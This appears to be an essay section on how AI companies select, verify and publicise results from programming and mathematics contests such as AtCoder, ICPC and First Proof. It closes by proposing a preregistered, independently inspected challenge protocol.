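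Even if contest results strongly predicted how well people do everyday software work, that would not show that they do so for models. A medallist who joined the depot's software team would spend months learning which programs read the parcel records, and could ask the clerk what the list was for. A model has to get that knowledge from what its harness and users supply.

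## How public challenges are arranged and reported

An AI company usually chooses which contest to enter and when, which model to use, how much computation to spend, and whether to announce the result. An accurate announcement can still mislead if the company would not have disclosed a worse result.

### Ten private trials and one announcement

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of winning any contest, and its developer tries ten contests without telling anyone. The chance of losing all ten is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. The developer therefore has about an 89% chance of having at least one win to announce.

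A developer might enter a system in several contests and announce only a win. Suppose a weak system has a 20% chance in each contest, and there are enough contests to give it about a 90% chance of winning at least one. A strong system with an 80% chance in each would almost certainly win at least one too. The strong system is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to produce the announcement, so readers learn almost nothing from it about the system's strength. If the developer had named a single contest in advance, a win would have been four times as likely with the strong system.

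A company can test its system on past contests without officially entering one. OpenAI did this with its 2026 AtCoder system, The Decoder reported, and human finalists prepare in the same way. But a company can then choose to enter only when its results look good. In 2025 OpenAI came second in AtCoder's heuristic final. It did not enter the algorithm final, for which its models were not good enough, according to Understanding AI, so the public saw no poor result there.

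When a company publishes no result from a contest, readers cannot tell whether it stayed out or did badly. The Decoder expected the 2026 IOI to be OpenAI's next target, but the company does not appear to have published a result. A bad result seems unlikely, given how well GPT-6 Astra later did on olympiad problems, but with a public list of planned entries, readers would not have had to guess.

Anthropic has been more open about its results. In 2025 it quietly entered its model Claude in seven cybersecurity contests and later published how it did in all of them. Claude finished in the top 3% of 10,460 teams in a contest for high school students. That result alone would have made the model look much more capable than it was, since it solved nothing in two of the hardest contests.

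A company can also choose which moment of a contest to report. In a contest run by Airbnb, Claude was in fourth place after an hour and finished 39th of about 180 teams two days later. In another, Claude started 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving house. It came 30th, and Anthropic calculated that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time. Anthropic gave both figures, which is fair, but companies probably look harder for luck that hurt their result than for luck that helped it.

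### Who checked what

A contest's judge can confirm that a program for the parcel problem passes the hidden tests, but cannot check whether an engineer at the company wrote half of it. An independent observer has to watch the run to rule that out. Even then, the observer may not know which model is running or how many copies there are without inspecting the code, the logs and the processors. The best check is for an outsider to repeat the run. Repeat runs also show how much luck was involved, as Nvidia's own did on the 2026 IOI problems.

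The table shows how far independent checking went, as far as the companies and organisers have disclosed it.

| Result | Who checked the answers | Who watched the run | Who inspected the system | Can outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mathematics olympiad 2025 | Former medallists, for OpenAI | Nobody independent | Nobody independent | No |
| Google, ICPC 2025 | The organiser | Nobody independent | Nobody independent | No |
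| OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | The organiser | The organiser, to an unknown extent | Nobody independent | Partly, since GPT-5 was on sale |
| OpenAI, AtCoder 2026 | The organiser | The public, but only the submissions | Nobody independent | No |
| Nvidia, IOI 2026 | The contest's platform | Nobody independent | Nobody independent | Not yet |
| First Proof, June 2026 | Independent referees | The organisers, who ran the systems | Anyone can read the code and logs | Yes, while the models are on sale |

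Nvidia may move up this scale, because Ficek and colleagues plan to release their competition model with instructions for running it. Google stated plainly that the ICPC had confirmed only its solutions. OpenAI's ICPC run is harder to place. The company referred to "ICPC oversight", and a commenter on jonathanirvings's post wondered what that had involved. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quoted a statement that the AI systems had the same "hardware specifications" as the students. This presumably refers to the computers that judged the programs, not the ones that ran the models.

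For AtCoder in 2026, the public has only an OpenAI employee's word about the model, the harness and the lack of internet access, and the cost of the win is in doubt. Secret human help is not a plausible explanation for the win, however, because there were two problems that none of the twelve finalists could solve.

A report of correct answers can also be wrong about how the system found them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, did not know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Bloom responded more favorably the following summer, when OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics, calling them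 "big news".

### First Proof, before and after the organisers took over

First Proof, a series of tests made from research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, has used both loose and strict arrangements. In February 2026 its organisers published ten problems and let anyone work on them for a week, but did not verify anything.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company used that freedom. Its internal model, which was still in training, solved two problems early on and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued. Staff sometimes suggested retrying approaches that had looked promising, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI at first thought a sixth proof was probably correct but later withdrew it. The company admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Its score of five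 out of ten therefore reflects the work of several versions of a model, with human help, over several days.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers ran the next batch themselves and accepted only systems built on publicly available models. They ran each system once on a fresh rented computer, with a 24-hour limit and no further human input. Referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and the organisers published the proofs, reports, costs, code and logs.

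The results of a careful test can still be misreported. The four systems between them produced acceptable solutions to seven of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* warns that this is not a 70% score for any one of them.

The strict rules excluded unreleased models, which are often the strongest. The public therefore still has to rely mostly on the leading companies to learn what those companies can do.

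### Sponsors and prizes

OpenAI sponsored both AtCoder championships in which it competed. The announcement on Codeforces mentioned the sponsorship and the 2025 exhibition match in the same sentence. Neither OpenAI nor AtCoder appears to have said how much OpenAI paid or whether the match was a condition of the sponsorship.

Defenders of sponsorship usually argue that it pays for contests that would not otherwise happen. AtCoder covers flights and hotels for 24 finalists, and its regular prizes in 2026 came to 2.8 million yen. An exhibition match also needs a leading AI system, which only a few companies can supply.

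Live public scoring also limits what a sponsor can distort. In the heuristic finals, viewers could follow the provisional scores all day, and AtCoder then ranked contestants' last programs on inputs not used during the contest. OpenAI sponsored the 2025 final and lost, and the organisers then picked a 2026 problem meant to favour its opponents. IBM had much more control over Deep Blue's 1997 match, and could refuse a rematch.

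A sponsor is more likely to benefit from what the organiser doesn't ask it to disclose. AtCoder's published rules for 2026 cover waiting times and overnight submissions, but they do not require OpenAI to name its model or report its processors and costs. There is no evidence that the sponsorship caused this omission, but an organiser that needs the sponsor to return next year would find it hard to insist on awkward disclosures.

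The Humanity Prevails Award gave finalists less reason to try to beat the AI than its name suggests. Suppose a finalist was leading the other humans but trailing the AI. Under the prizes that AtCoder listed, overtaking the AI would earn another 600,000 yen, while slipping to second among the humans would cost 700,000. A risky change to the program would make sense only if it was more likely to put the finalist ahead of the AI than to lose them first place among the humans. Careful play was probably the better choice for most of the contest.

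First Proof also takes money from AI companies. Its organisers asked for unrestricted donations from companies whose systems they considered testing, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave them. The organisers spend the money on creating problems and grading solutions, not on paying the editors. Problem authors also had to promise not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. These rules protect the grading well, but First Proof still has to keep its donors willing to give.

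Experts who write about such results may also have a stake in them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey that covers First Proof, discloses that nine of its authors developed or led one of the four systems tested. In a field this small, expecting experts to disclose their interests is more realistic than trying to find experts who have none.

### Open challenges and wagers

Hume's open challenge to beat Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic's old hiring test offered only the attention of the company's recruiters, not money. The challenge appeals to people who want a job there or enjoy such puzzles, but an excellent engineer who is happy elsewhere has little reason to spend a week on it.

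The investment firm Paradigm now hosts a public leaderboard for the test. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists Claude Fable 5 at 999 cycles after a single four-hour attempt, 27% fewer than Opus 4.5's best result of 1,363. It warns that the models' figures come from single runs that others may not be able to reproduce. Paradigm tests each entrant's program on nine random inputs and counts the worst result, so a lucky input doesn't help. The published rules don't forbid AI assistance, so an entry below 999 cycles wouldn't necessarily show that a person can beat Fable 5, because the entrant may have used the model.

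An unclaimed prize is weak evidence that a model is hard to beat unless we know how many capable people tried for it. Suppose 2% of experts could beat a model with a week's work. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18% if ten of them try and 98% if 200 try. Organisers who report that a prize is unclaimed should therefore also report how many people made a serious attempt.

The size of the prize affects how many experts enter. METR paid the developers in its first productivity trial $150 an hour, which comes to $6,000 for a 40-hour week. An expert who expects a 10% chance of winning would need a prize of $60,000 to earn as much on average for a week's work. Smaller prizes mostly attract people who are confident, who have time to spare, or who would have tried without a prize.

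No finalist won the Humanity Prevails Award in 2026. This is better evidence than most unclaimed prizes provide, because the organisers had selected strong competitors, who all had to attempt the problems anyway. But the finalists had only one chance in each division, so the result doesn't show how often they would lose.

Some prizes are for machines instead of people, such as the K Prize, for which Konwinski (2024) offered $1 million for an open-source AI system that solved more than 90% of a new set of real software issues. To prevent contamination, the organisers collected the issues only after entrants had submitted their systems. AIChief's *AI Coding Contest's First Winner Scores Just 7.5%* contrasts that score with the 75% that top systems were getting on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the gap may be due to contamination, but the contest was also designed to favour smaller, open models.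 The low score is therefore weak evidence about the best commercial systems of the time, and no evidence about today's.

Wagers have one advantage over announcements because the two sides must agree beforehand on what counts as winning, but they can still agree on a poor test. In September 2025, a commenter under jonathanirvings's post offered to bet $100 that within a year an AI would beat Gennady Korotkevich in three out of ten top-division Codeforces rounds. An AI exactly as good as Korotkevich would beat him in at least three of ten rounds about 95% of the time. One that beat him in only a fifth of rounds would still win the bet 32% of the time, so the commenter could have won with an AI much weaker than Korotkevich. The commenter did not name a system, and nobody in the thread accepted the bet.

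### A better protocol

A fairer public challenge could combine First Proof's controls with a proper human comparison. First Proof has no human competitors. Its problem authors took from several days to several months over their solutions, whereas the AI systems had 24 hours for all ten problems.

Suppose an organiser holds ten five-hour algorithm contests over a month. Before the first, the company entering an AI system names its model and harness and agrees not to change either. If the model is unreleased, the company can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that would change if the files did. An inspector can later check that the files in use match the hash.

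The problems should be new and sealed, and the setters should not choose them by testing which ones AI fails to solve. Abouzaid and colleagues tried their candidate problems on several leading models beforehand, and none of the models solved any of the final ten. This testing helped keep out easy problems, but it also means the results understate how well AI would do on a random sample of similar research problems.

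The organiser should publish the rules and the planned analysis before the first contest, a practice called preregistration. *norregel* (2026), a test of language models on Norwegian law, published its preregistration about twelve minutes before the first logged attempt to run a test question. The list of models went online only the next day, which is a common gap, and two entries changed in the meantime, one of them after the researchers had discarded a partial run. The report lists every change, so readers can see what happened, but publishing the list of models before the first run would have been better.

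The rules also have to cover mishaps. One system in First Proof's second batch produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, and Claude once started half an hour late. Counting such failures as losses is harsh but simple, and it removes the temptation to recalculate the results afterwards.

A challenge series should score every batch the same way. First Proof changed its grading method between its second and third batches, so *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining their results into one success rate. Systems should also work under the same conditions, or reports should at least list the differences beside the scores. In the third batch, released in October 2026, an academic harness called ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Both could search the web, but two of the other three systems could not, according to *Continual Graph Memory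 and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

The organiser could pay six top competitors for every contest. Three, chosen at random each time, would work alone, and the other three would work with the same AI system. If the assisted competitors regularly beat the system on its own, people still add something.

The AI system wins a contest if it finishes ahead of at least two of the three people working alone. If all four are equally good, each finishing order is equally likely, so the system wins half the time. If the contests are also independent, ten of them have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, equally likely sequences of wins and losses. Of these, 45 have exactly eight wins, 10 have nine and 1 has ten, so the probability of at least eight wins is 56/1,024, or about 5.5%.

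Eight wins in ten contests would be fairly strong evidence that the system was better than the people it faced at this kind of contest, but a better system could still win only seven. A system that wins 80% of contests in the long run would win at least eight of ten only 68% of the time, and one that wins 60% would do so only 17% of the time, so detecting a smaller advantage takes a longer series.

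Unreported series would also make this calculation misleading. A company that privately ran ten such series with a system no better than its opponents would have a 43% chance of at least one series with eight or more wins. The organiser must therefore announce the series in advance and publish the result whatever it is.

Finally, the company should report how much computation and money it used, and publish its logs. Sakana AI did this for its winning AtCoder agent, so it is practical, at least for a company whose agent runs on other companies' models. OpenAI might object that detailed logs would help competitors. In that case, an inspector could read the logs in confidence, and the company could publish the processor hours, the number of attempts and the total cost.

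Paying six people for 50 hours each would cost $45,000 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. The best competitors might want several times that, and writing fifty or so good new problems would also be expensive, but these are small sums for the companies involved. The harder problem is that a company can't control how a defeat is reported once it has agreed to publish the result even if it loses. AtCoder could start with the least demanding terms by requiring entrants in its next exhibition match to name their system and state their costs.
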